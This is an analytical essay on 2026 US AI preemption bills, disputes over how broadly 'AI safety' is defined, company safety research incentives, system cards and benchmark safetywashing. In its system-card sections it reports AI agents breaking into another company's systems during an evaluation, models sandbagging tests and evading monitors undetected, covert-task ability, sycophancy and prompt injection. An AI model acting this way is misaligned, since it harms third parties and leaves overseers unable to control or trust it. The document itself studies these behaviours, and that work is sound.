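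In return, the bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists laws that Trahan's office said the bill would displace, including frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The training-data law matters to artists who want to know whether companies have used their work, and the bill offered no obvious substitute.

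States would keep their powers over how people use AI. In an interview for *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan said that states could still regulate AI in hiring, housing, healthcare and credit, and that general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would survive. She called the draft "an opening bid" and wanted the ban to expire so that Congress would have to reconsider it.

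Opponents did not trust the distinction between development and use. A law that requires a chatbot to recognise a suicidal user, for example, regulates use, but a company might have to retrain the model to comply and could argue in court that the law regulates development. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the preemption clause in this way.

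### Why the alliance opposed the draft

Unions rejected the draft outright. The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions began their joint statement with "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. Obernolte and Trahan had tried to offer workers something with a workforce title, which covered education grants, better labour market data, forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI, and disclosures under the law that requires notice of mass layoffs. Most of this would help the government measure or prepare for job losses. It would not let workers challenge the software their managers use, and the states would probably remain unions' best hope of getting such a law.

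Civil society groups, too, mostly objected to the loss of state powers. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, J.B. Branch, a policy lawyer at the consumer group, called the draft a "disastrous proposal". In Issue One's *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy*, Isabel Sunderland of the political reform group complained that it would stop states from acting and offer no strong federal protections instead. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, as saying the bill would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return".

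Haworth's word "nothing" makes sense as a description of the audits if one counts only benefits for children, consumers and victims of discrimination. It leaves out any reduction in the risk of catastrophe from auditing companies whose models might help to make weapons. The remark is therefore good evidence that at least one ally would not have accepted the trade that people worried about catastrophe had to consider.

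ARI's reaction was more surprising, because it is one of the main groups that lobby for AI safety. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. ARI had started advertising against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, earlier that week. Over the previous month it had gathered thousands of petitions there with partners including Public Citizen and the AI safety campaign group Encode. Trahan's plans were well known by then, but ARI was asking voters to reject preemption before anyone outside the negotiations could have weighed it against the final text.

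### Leicht's criticism

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks ARI made a mistake. He admits he liked the draft and wanted safety groups to take it more seriously. He says ARI's advertisements didn't mention the bill's merits for safety and instead emphasized murders, school shootings and civil rights. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht's explanation is that the groups opposing preemption had committed to allies who would never accept preemption in return for a law mainly about frontier AI. He argues that the alliance had been ideal for defeating the moratorium, but child safety groups, unions and populists had different aims, and its leaders could not easily redirect it. He also says the leading safety groups wanted to defeat any early deal because they expected state laws and growing public concern to bring a better federal offer.

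His account fits the unions' response and Haworth's remark, but some people who cared mainly about catastrophe had their own reasons to object. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would preempt so many state laws.

Brendan Steinhauser's objection is harder to classify. He runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it fell short of what was needed to protect Americans from the dangers of advanced AI. That could mean the draft was too weak on those risks. But his examples of better state laws concerned child safety and consumer protection, so his objection also supports Leicht's view that broad alliances bring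 in other concerns.

There was a serious case that the draft was too weak on advanced AI. It treated a model as acceptably safe if the expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer claims that a model will produce $1 trillion in benefits and admits a 5% chance that it will cause $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, or 0.5% of the claimed benefits, so the model would pass. The developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits, and an auditor would struggle to disprove the claim. Someone who fears extinction might reject this standard even if the draft took no power from any state.

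The strongest evidence against Leicht's claim came on 23 July, when Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor bill with different terms, the FRONTIER Act, which dealt only with frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a narrower preemption clause that would stop states from adding new duties on independent audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The clause no longer covered everything to do with development, and states could still protect children and regulate use. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

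Several critics became much friendlier. Encode, one of ARI's partners in the petition campaign, called the bill "meaningfully better" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of comments published by Lori Trahan's office. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, and Leicht himself thought it was worth trying to pass. The collection includes only supportive comments, and none from a union, but it shows that some members of the alliance would consider preemption on better terms.

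ARI changed its position only partly. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the revisions but objected that preemption would start immediately, while the market for independent auditors might take years to develop. He also noted that the three-year limit was gone, which would make the ban permanent. He warned that courts might read the clause broadly enough to affect laws that protect patients and consumers, and he opposed letting companies decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified its release.

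Most of those objections would make sense to someone who cared only about catastrophe. A gap of several years between losing state audits and gaining federal ones is dangerous whatever one thinks about chatbots and children. ARI's July response therefore looks more like bargaining over terms than a refusal to make a deal with Congress. Leicht's claim is more convincing about the unions than about the alliance as a whole.

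### How each ally can remove a deal

A simplified example shows why agreement becomes harder as an alliance grows. Imagine three laws that all require the same audits of frontier developers. Law A bans all state laws on AI development for three years. Law B bans state laws permanently, but only on a few subjects connected with catastrophic risk. Law C sets a federal minimum and lets any state go further. The positions below are invented, though each resembles one that somebody took in 2026.

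| Member whose support the law needs | Accepts A | Accepts B | Accepts C | Laws still possible after this member joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group concerned only with catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes | A, B, C |
| Legislator who wants one national rulebook | Yes | Yes | No | A, B |
| Artists who want to keep state laws on training data | No | Yes | Yes | B |
| Union that wants states free to pass stronger laws | No | No | Yes | None |

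Each law would satisfy at least two members, and no member would reject them all. But after the union joins, no law satisfies everyone, and audits don't happen even though they all accept them. The alliance could still easily defeat the proposed 2025 moratorium, since most members would dislike it for their own reasons.

When a new ally joins, members can sometimes still reach a deal by adding to the law instead of choosing among fixed versions. The union might accept B if it also gave workers a right to challenge automated dismissals. The legislator would have to accept that addition too, and one who wants lighter regulation for business might not. The workforce title in the June draft was an attempt at this kind of exchange, but the unions evidently thought it offered too little.

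Allies also bring votes, and a law acceptable to a small group may have no chance of passing without them. An ally is worth having if it adds enough votes to justify the deals it rules out. Almost any ally met that test for the moratorium. For a law on frontier safety, a group focused on catastrophe might do better with a smaller alliance that included some companies. One point in favour of this is that large developers and safety advocates already both supported disclosure and independent audits, according to Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who spoke to Saxena (2026) for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

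Fiefia, the Utah legislator, is inside the alliance and also favored a division of responsibilities that could make a deal possible. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he wanted states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to Law B. He still opposed the proposed preemption, and the July version would have blocked the main parts of his own bill on frontier models.

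### Did waiting bring better terms?

Safety groups that opposed the June draft were right that a better offer would come. The July version narrowed preemption within seven weeks, and on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive and is roughly Law C. She also planned new rules about AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these as disclosure and audit requirements for such work, along with wider reporting of safety incidents.

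It is less clear how much of this improvement the alliance caused. Carson said the July changes answered some of the public interest groups' concerns, which suggests the pressure worked. But specialists like Bullock had also asked for changes, and Trahan had always intended to revise the draft. The political situation had also changed by November. Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

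Whether to wait for a better bill depends on how likely each version is to pass. Suppose the June draft would have removed 40 units of risk and the November version would remove 60. If the June draft had only a 10% chance of becoming law, its expected reduction was 4 units, and waiting was better as long as the November version had at least a 7% chance. If support from ARI and its allies would have raised the June draft's chance to 60%, its expected reduction was 24 units, and the November version would need a 40% chance to match it. Both thresholds would be higher if a law could have prevented harm in the meantime.

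Most people seem to have thought the first case was closer to the truth. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a law firm's analysis from June, reports that many observers expected the draft to fail because of opposition from parts of industry and from members of Congress. Leicht also thought the draft would probably never have passed. His main complaint is that if safety groups run hostile advertisements against a legislator who offers a compromise on frontier safety, other legislators may decide not to offer one.

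So far, Trahan's behaviour counts against that fear. She faced the advertisements in her state, improved the bill and kept working on it after the election. Politicians who stayed silent for fear of similar treatment would be much harder to find, so her example can't show how common they are.

Waiting had not produced a law by early December 2026. Obernolte and Trahan had split the June draft into separate bills, and 11 of them had cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November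 he still hoped to finish before the new Congress began on 3 January 2027. But he had not agreed to Trahan's latest changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. She had released a summary of the new version but not its full text.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have a comfortable majority in the House and 56 seats in the Senate. They will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. An alliance that could defeat preemption with votes from both parties will still have to persuade some Republicans to accept a law that gives industry little of what it wants. At the panel Keith reported on, Matt Schruers, whose trade association represents technology companies, said he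 wanted a harmonised national approach, but a federal minimum that 50 states can exceed in different ways won't provide that.

### Did the alliances need a broad definition?

Neither alliance needed its members to agree that "AI safety" covers every harm. The 2025 alliance called for deleting a ban on state laws, and the June 2026 alliance called for rejecting a bill that would preempt such laws. Unions talked mainly about protecting workers and the public. The Progressive Caucus listed civil rights, consumer protection and safety as separate kinds of state authority, which would be unnecessary if safety already included the other two. The Future of Life Institute could sign a letter about discrimination at work without deciding that it was an AI safety problem.

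One test for a conflationary alliance is to replace its slogan with what each member means by it and see whether the alliance survives. "Delete the moratorium" passes this test because every member wants the same words removed from the same bill. Steinhauser's principle that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" is much less likely to pass, because a union would expect the standard to protect workers from their employers, while a biosecurity group would expect it to protect the public from weapons. They could agree on the principle for years and then disagree about the first draft of the standard. Narrowing the meaning of "AI safety" would not prevent this, since "protection" and "guardrails" are just as vague.

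The broad use of "safety" may still have affected the alliance's influence. Roll Call reported that the June draft drew immediate opposition from groups focused on AI safety, and quoted Carson, who spoke about families and communities. A legislator who understood "AI safety" narrowly could have concluded that experts on catastrophe thought the draft would do little to prevent one, although Bullock considered its frontier rules the best yet proposed at the federal level. Leicht wonders how many sympathetic policymakers trusted the safety groups and dismissed the draft without reading it closely, but nobody knows the number. Carson's July statement would have been more informative to such a policymaker, because he mentioned the danger to patients and consumers separately from the danger of letting companies release high-risk models.

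## How company product concerns enter the meaning of safety

A company that wants to sell an AI model has to control what the model says and does. A bank won't put a chatbot on its website if the chatbot insults customers, invents interest rates or leaks account details. The company selling the model therefore has commercial reasons to prevent these failures, however "AI safety" is defined. Under the broad definition, dealing with these product concerns also counts as safety work, because insults, false financial advice and leaks all do harm.

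People who object to the broad definition expect it to affect what companies do. A manager with money for ten new safety staff can hire people to reduce the errors that customers complain about, or people to study whether a future model might deceive its developers. The first group will help win contracts this year, while the second may never earn anything. If both count as safety, the manager can hire only the first group and truthfully report more safety staff. For example, a company's safety staff could double from 100 to 200 in two years if the number working on product behaviour rose from 60 to 170 while the number working on catastrophic risk fell from 40 to 30.

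A company would prefer profitable work under any definition. The broad term makes the effects of that preference harder to notice, because employees, journalists and legislators who would have objected to the fall from 40 to 30 may hear only about the rise from 100 to 200. So the argument needs evidence that companies favour safety work that is also profitable, and that the word "safety" helps them do it.

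### Safety research that also sells

There is fairly good evidence that companies favour such work. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. They then asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful.

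The largest group, 39% of the papers, was about improving human feedback. The best-known technique is to fine-tune a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, and it also made chatbots much more helpful. Only 4% of the papers were about power-seeking. Delaney and colleagues point out that limits on power-seeking could make a model less valuable, since a customer who wants an AI system to run a supply chain needs it to plan and persistently pursue a goal. They found no papers on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

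Interpretability fits the pattern less well. Its commercial benefits are indirect, yet it made up 24% of the papers, most of them from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than its incentives do.

One narrow definition of safety covered only research that could help prevent large-scale misuse or accidents. Within it, commercially useful work still took priority. Even under a narrow definition, then, a company can choose the research on catastrophic risk that also improves its products.

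Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much broader definition and compared companies with universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "alignment" and "privacy", then had a language model reject papers that weren't about safety or reliability. A language model sorted the remaining 1,178 into eight categories. For most comparisons they divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

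Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and they say that only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. This suggests that companies had not filled the broad category with work on everyday harms such as bias, misinformation and addictive chatbots. Companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%. But only 4% of company papers, and 6% of academic ones, dealt with high-risk subjects in the use of AI products. The table gives the numbers for some of these subjects, after the adjustment for authorship.

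| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, factual mistakes and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Universities published about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as companies overall, and about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. Companies published nearly as many as universities on errors. We would expect this pattern if product concerns shaped company research, since customers notice wrong answers, while most victims of misinformation aren't customers. But the numbers are small, and a keyword search will miss some papers.

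Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives, since a company that studies how its chatbot makes teenagers dependent may produce evidence for a lawsuit against itself. They also blame a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model as the source of danger and neglects how people use it. On that account, fear of catastrophe has drawn companies' attention away from present harms, which is the reverse of dilution.

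Readers can't separate these causes using the study's data because its alignment category includes both making a model helpful and stopping it from deceiving people or seeking power. The testing category also includes ordinary performance benchmarks, some of which may measure only capability.

Published papers are also a poor guide to where staff spend their time. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use both in their products. Companies may put the work that sells best straight into products without publishing it. Strauss and colleagues also found that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company wanted to keep results from competitors.

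### Leike's resignation and what has changed since

The best-known complaint from inside a company came from Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In a public statement, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to work more on subjects ranging from security and monitoring to AI's effects on society, so he wasn't defending only the narrow definition. He described a company openly putting products ahead of safety, which could happen under either definition, and did not accuse OpenAI of relabelling product work as safety.

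Earlier that year, Google had made a change closer to the predicted one, moving most of its Responsible Innovation team into Trust and Safety. The team had reviewed new projects against Google's AI principles, while Trust and Safety protects the users of its products. A reviewer who asks whether Google should build something may have less influence in a department responsible for existing products. But the team's work was ethical review, which many people who use the narrow definition wouldn't have counted as safety.

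*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concluded that competing AI firms were largely putting off dealing with catastrophic risks until they arrived. It called this a market failure and proposed compulsory insurance, so that insurers would require minimum precautions. Firms would then have to work on catastrophic risk to do business, as they already have to work to prevent rude chatbot responses.

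An incident in July 2026 had a similar effect at OpenAI. During a cyber evaluation, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, describes new controls on the company's own use of such models. OpenAI isolated them more strictly, encrypted saved copies and began monitoring all their tool use. New models also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and OpenAI paused internal work that didn't comply.

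These controls, which include the kind of monitoring and security that Leike had wanted more of, cost money and slow people down. But the incident gave OpenAI ordinary business reasons to adopt them, since a company whose agents break into other companies may lose customers and face lawsuits. Small failures can make loss of control a product concern in this way, but a catastrophe without smaller warnings would create that incentive too late.

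### Two system cards from September 2026

Developers publish system cards with new models to report what they tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) appeared two days before OpenAI's and covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Its safety chapters fill about 125 pages, which divide roughly as follows:

- 23 pages on product behaviour, including child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, bias, elections and factual errors
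- 43 pages on misuse, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and attacks that use or target AI agents
- 56 pages on loss of control, including whether the model misleads people, hides its abilities during tests or evades monitors

The other three pages explain how Anthropic assesses risk. Some of this sorting is debatable. Nine of the misuse pages are about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Those pages could go under product behaviour, because a sensible business wouldn't buy an agent that obeyed such instructions. Product behaviour would then have 32 pages, though loss of control would still be the largest category.

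OpenAI's card begins with seven points about safety. Three concern loss of control: how well aligned Astra is, how OpenAI monitors it, and how easily it could evade monitors. One concerns jailbreaks, and another cyber capabilities that could do harm through misuse or the model's own actions. The last two are mainly about how Astra behaves in use, such as whether it makes unauthorised purchases and how it treats users under 18.

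| | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product behaviour | Safer responses about self-harm and to users under 18, with fewer needless refusals | Rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics; slightly less accurate on factual questions than Mythos 5 |
| Misuse | Much harder to jailbreak, but the first OpenAI model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability | Could help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon; gives bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models |
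| Loss of control | Better at staying within its authorised scope, but harder to monitor | Slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5; Anthropic now calls the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low instead of very low |

Both cards report on catastrophic risk as part of safety, alongside product behaviour. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control among those they counted in 2024, but both cards now include results on it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was one of the most capable models it had tested at completing covert tasks without detection.

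However, page counts show only what companies choose to report, and a large moderation department may need fewer pages than a much smaller team. Legal duties may also explain some of the attention to catastrophe. Anthropic says it assesses severe risks under a compliance framework written for rules including California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

OpenAI's card also shows how much a general claim of improved safety could hide. In one set of tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was less likely to write down incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. OpenAI notes that these findings come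 largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also lists them separately near the start, as critics of the broad term would want.

Both companies also accept some lost business. Anthropic's cyber filters block some harmless requests because the company wanted a wider safety margin. OpenAI said before the launch that it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. A company that did only profitable safety work would have less reason to do either, although preventing customers from launching a major cyberattack also protects its reputation.

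A system card can cover the right subjects even if the safety work it describes is inadequate. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz split his discussion of an earlier Anthropic card into two articles. The first covered everyday alignment and the model's own welfare, and the second covered sabotage, deception and catastrophic risk, which he thought mattered most. He agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but thought the process behind the decision was breaking down.

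### Where product work stops helping

Supporters of a broad definition can reply that product work also reduces catastrophic risk, because the same training can stop both abuse and weapons instructions. OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. Schools and banks that pay for a better-behaved chatbot therefore also fund research that biosecurity specialists want.

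Customers will stop paying for improvements before those specialists are satisfied. If every prompt injection had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and deployed systems have other defences. A shop might reasonably accept that failure rate for an agent that orders stationery, but nobody should accept it for one that controls a chemical plant.

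Filters and refusals are also designed for cases where the danger comes from the user. They do much less about a model that behaves well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Better scores on ordinary requests can't rule out that a model is doing this.

Product training can even make a model less trustworthy. Strauss and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others that found models tend to favour agreeable, well-written answers over better ones, probably because the people who rate answers do too. A company whose users enjoy flattery has a commercial reason to leave some of it in. Delaney and colleagues add that people will find answers harder to judge as models become more capable. Human feedback, the largest category in their count, may therefore become less reliable when developers most need to supervise systems that know more than they do.

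### Safety-washing with a narrow definition

Safety-washing means presenting work as reducing a risk when it does little or nothing to reduce it. Critics of the broad definition worry that companies will present making chatbots polite as this kind of work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think companies can also safety-wash by talking about future disasters while resisting rules on the harm their products do now. For example, a developer could fund a small team to study extinction and then oppose a law on chatbots for teenagers, saying that the law has nothing to do with safety. The team might be sincere, but nobody could check for years whether its work had prevented anything.

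They see a similar danger in treating safety as a branch of engineering. A company could then claim to take safety seriously while ignoring theoretical work on autonomous agents, because engineers have no established method for it.

Silva and Oduro reported that most companies' safety frameworks have no triggers for discrimination. NVIDIA's framework is an exception, under which large-scale unlawful discrimination leads to a review by an independent ethics committee. Strauss and colleagues found a lack of attention to bias in company research. Both findings give the argument some support, but neither shows that a company used talk of catastrophe to resist a rule. Both 2026 cards report tests on self-harm and young users, which counts against the strongest version of the argument.

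Testing for the two kinds of safety-washing would require different records. To show that a broad definition hides neglect of catastrophe, researchers would need several years of company data on staff and computing power, divided by type of risk. Evidence that work on catastrophe shrank while a company advertised growth in its total safety work would support the claim, especially if this happened mostly at companies that define safety broadly. Leike's complaint about computing power suggests one thing to measure, but he described only one team.

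Researchers could test Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim by comparing what companies tell legislators about different bills. The claim would gain support if companies that define safety narrowly accepted weak rules on catastrophe and cited those rules as a reason to reject others on discrimination or child safety. A company could also use both definitions, the broad one when it reports its staff numbers and the narrow one when it lobbies. Fixing the definition would make this switching harder, but a company could still do either kind of safety-washing if nobody could see how it divided its resources.

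### Should limits on speech count as safety?

Some people who fear catastrophe argue that restrictions on what a model may say should not be called safety. Such restrictions have drawbacks, and whoever chooses them may not have the public's interests in mind. For example, a company could stop its chatbot from discussing a lawsuit against the company and call that a safety measure. Most people want to prevent a disaster, but many dislike being told what a chatbot may discuss. If both disaster prevention and these restrictions are called safety, companies can use support for preventing disasters to justify the restrictions, and anger about restrictions, like the anger Gemini's pictures caused, can spread to efforts to prevent disasters.

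The argument goes too far if it covers everything a model says, because instructions for making a nerve agent and messages encouraging a teenager to kill himself are also words. A more defensible version would treat words as a safety matter only when they are likely to lead to serious injury. This would exclude from safety most rules about opinions, taste and a company's image, which a developer could call its content policy. Hard cases would remain, such as false medical advice that harms only a few of its readers.

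Anthropic's card reports tests of political even-handedness in the same chapter as child safety and self-harm. Customers have good reasons to want a model that treats both parties fairly, and a biased one could do real damage if millions of people relied on it for news. But someone who thinks a safety team shouldn't be responsible for a model's politics may trust the rest of the chapter less, including the child safety results.

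## How a broad term can mislead policymakers about progress

A legislator with no time for a long system card may hear only that a new model is safer than the last one. If she also knows that "AI safety" includes the prevention of extinction, she may reason like this:

1. AI safety has improved.
2. Extinction risk is part of AI safety.
3. Therefore extinction risk has fallen.

Total crime can fall in a year when murders rise, because thefts far outnumber murders. But if theft and murder usually rise and fall together, a fall in total crime is some evidence that murders fell too. How badly a broad term misleads policymakers therefore depends on whether the things it covers tend to improve together.

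A legislator who used the narrow definition could not make this particular mistake, because she would not count a model's better answers about elections and eating disorders as progress on safety.

### An average of ten harms

A government might score its protection against each of ten harms from 0 to 100 and give each the same weight. Nine might be everyday harms, such as biased lending and false medical advice, and the tenth might be loss of control over advanced AI systems.

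| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine everyday harms | 50 | 80 |
| Control of advanced systems | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 50 | 76 |

A minister can truthfully announce that the index has risen by 26 points, even though control has got worse. The average would have reached 72 even if the control score had fallen to zero.

Different weights would help only if they were extreme, since control would need 75% of the total weight to keep the average at 50. Someone who thinks extinction matters more than everything else might accept that, but someone who doubts the danger might think 10% is too much. The government could instead publish only the lowest score, which fell from 50 to 40, but that would hide nine real improvements.

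A narrow index can also mislead policymakers, because the problem comes from averaging. If a government averaged scores for bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, better filters against bioweapons could hide a decline in control over AI systems. A broad term makes this more likely because it adds many harms that companies already have commercial reasons to reduce and report.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

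Real safety scores have behaved somewhat like the invented ones. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. They examined whether models did better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable in general.

They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This stopped a test with widely spread scores from counting for more than the others. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. It gives a list of weights, PC1, with one weight for each test.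 The capability score of model *i* is the weighted sum of its results:

capability score of model *i* = (B · PC1)*ᵢ*

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues next ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scores so that a higher number always meant safer. For each benchmark they calculated Spearman's correlation with the capability score, which compares two rankings. It is 100% if the safety and capability rankings match and −100% if one is the exact reverse of the other. With four models, swapping one neighbouring pair in otherwise matching rankings gives 80%. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They treated anything below 40% as low.

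| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, a task used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people would like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
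| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite the jailbreak | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge that would help with a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study rose strongly with capability. They also rose with the computing power that developers used in training, which Ren and colleagues could estimate for 21 of the models. A developer could therefore improve a score for truthfulness or ethics just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", using the word more specifically than usual.

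The last rows are more relevant to the faulty inference. Larger models from this period typically did better on moral knowledge and common misconceptions, but they also flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so the different parts of safety did not improve together. The weapons benchmark measures a model's knowledge, though, and a company can add filters that stop the model from sharing it.

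Their results on calibration show how a single score can conceal a decline. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy, and lower is better. For a model that always reports the same confidence *c* and is right a proportion *p* of the time, the score is

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

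Suppose an old model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). A new model is right 90% of the time but assigns 99% confidence to every answer. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is about 0.10 because its higher accuracy outweighs its worse calibration. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

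Even specialists misuse such scores. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with ambiguous context and another whose context gives the answer. The second set mainly tests reading, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on it as a measure of safety for its Gemma models.

### How far to trust those correlations

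The figures are dated, because Ren and colleagues tested models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which had little in common with the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2026. Developers may since have trained models to flatter less, or found methods that make jailbreaks harder as models improve. Ren and colleagues expected such changes and recommended repeating the measurements whenever training methods changed.

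The wide range of model sizes probably raised some of the correlations. A test can easily separate a tiny model from one hundreds of times larger but be of little use for judging which of two leading models is safer. A regulator choosing between the latest models from two companies would need correlations calculated among models of that class.

Several of the researchers had helped create benchmarks in the study. They concluded that one of their own, the weapons test, was not prone to safetywashing, but they also criticised ETHICS, which some of them had helped write.

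The broadest conclusion Ren and colleagues draw goes further than their data. They call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research, partly because scores on their two alignment benchmarks rise with capability. But those benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people prefer, so high scores don't address the fear that a future model will deceive its developers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current alignment benchmarks fail to capture such cases, which is a reason to build better tests.

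A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients who rely on it are safer, and a hospital should want to know that. The correlation suggests only that this improvement may happen without help from safety researchers, who could then work on something else. Even with an 80% correlation, a model can be unusually safe for its level of ability.

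Researchers can also use the same benchmark to compare safety methods on a single model. Capability then stays roughly fixed, so a better score is more likely to reflect a better method. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep to this practice once a benchmark becomes popular, and recommend tests designed to control for capability.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would have one too. Scores on the weapons test depend on capability almost as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but they get worse as capability rises. A developer could therefore improve its score on the weapons test by releasing a less capable model, which really would be safer in that respect.

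### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to the invented index because it gives each company one overall grade for safety. The summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

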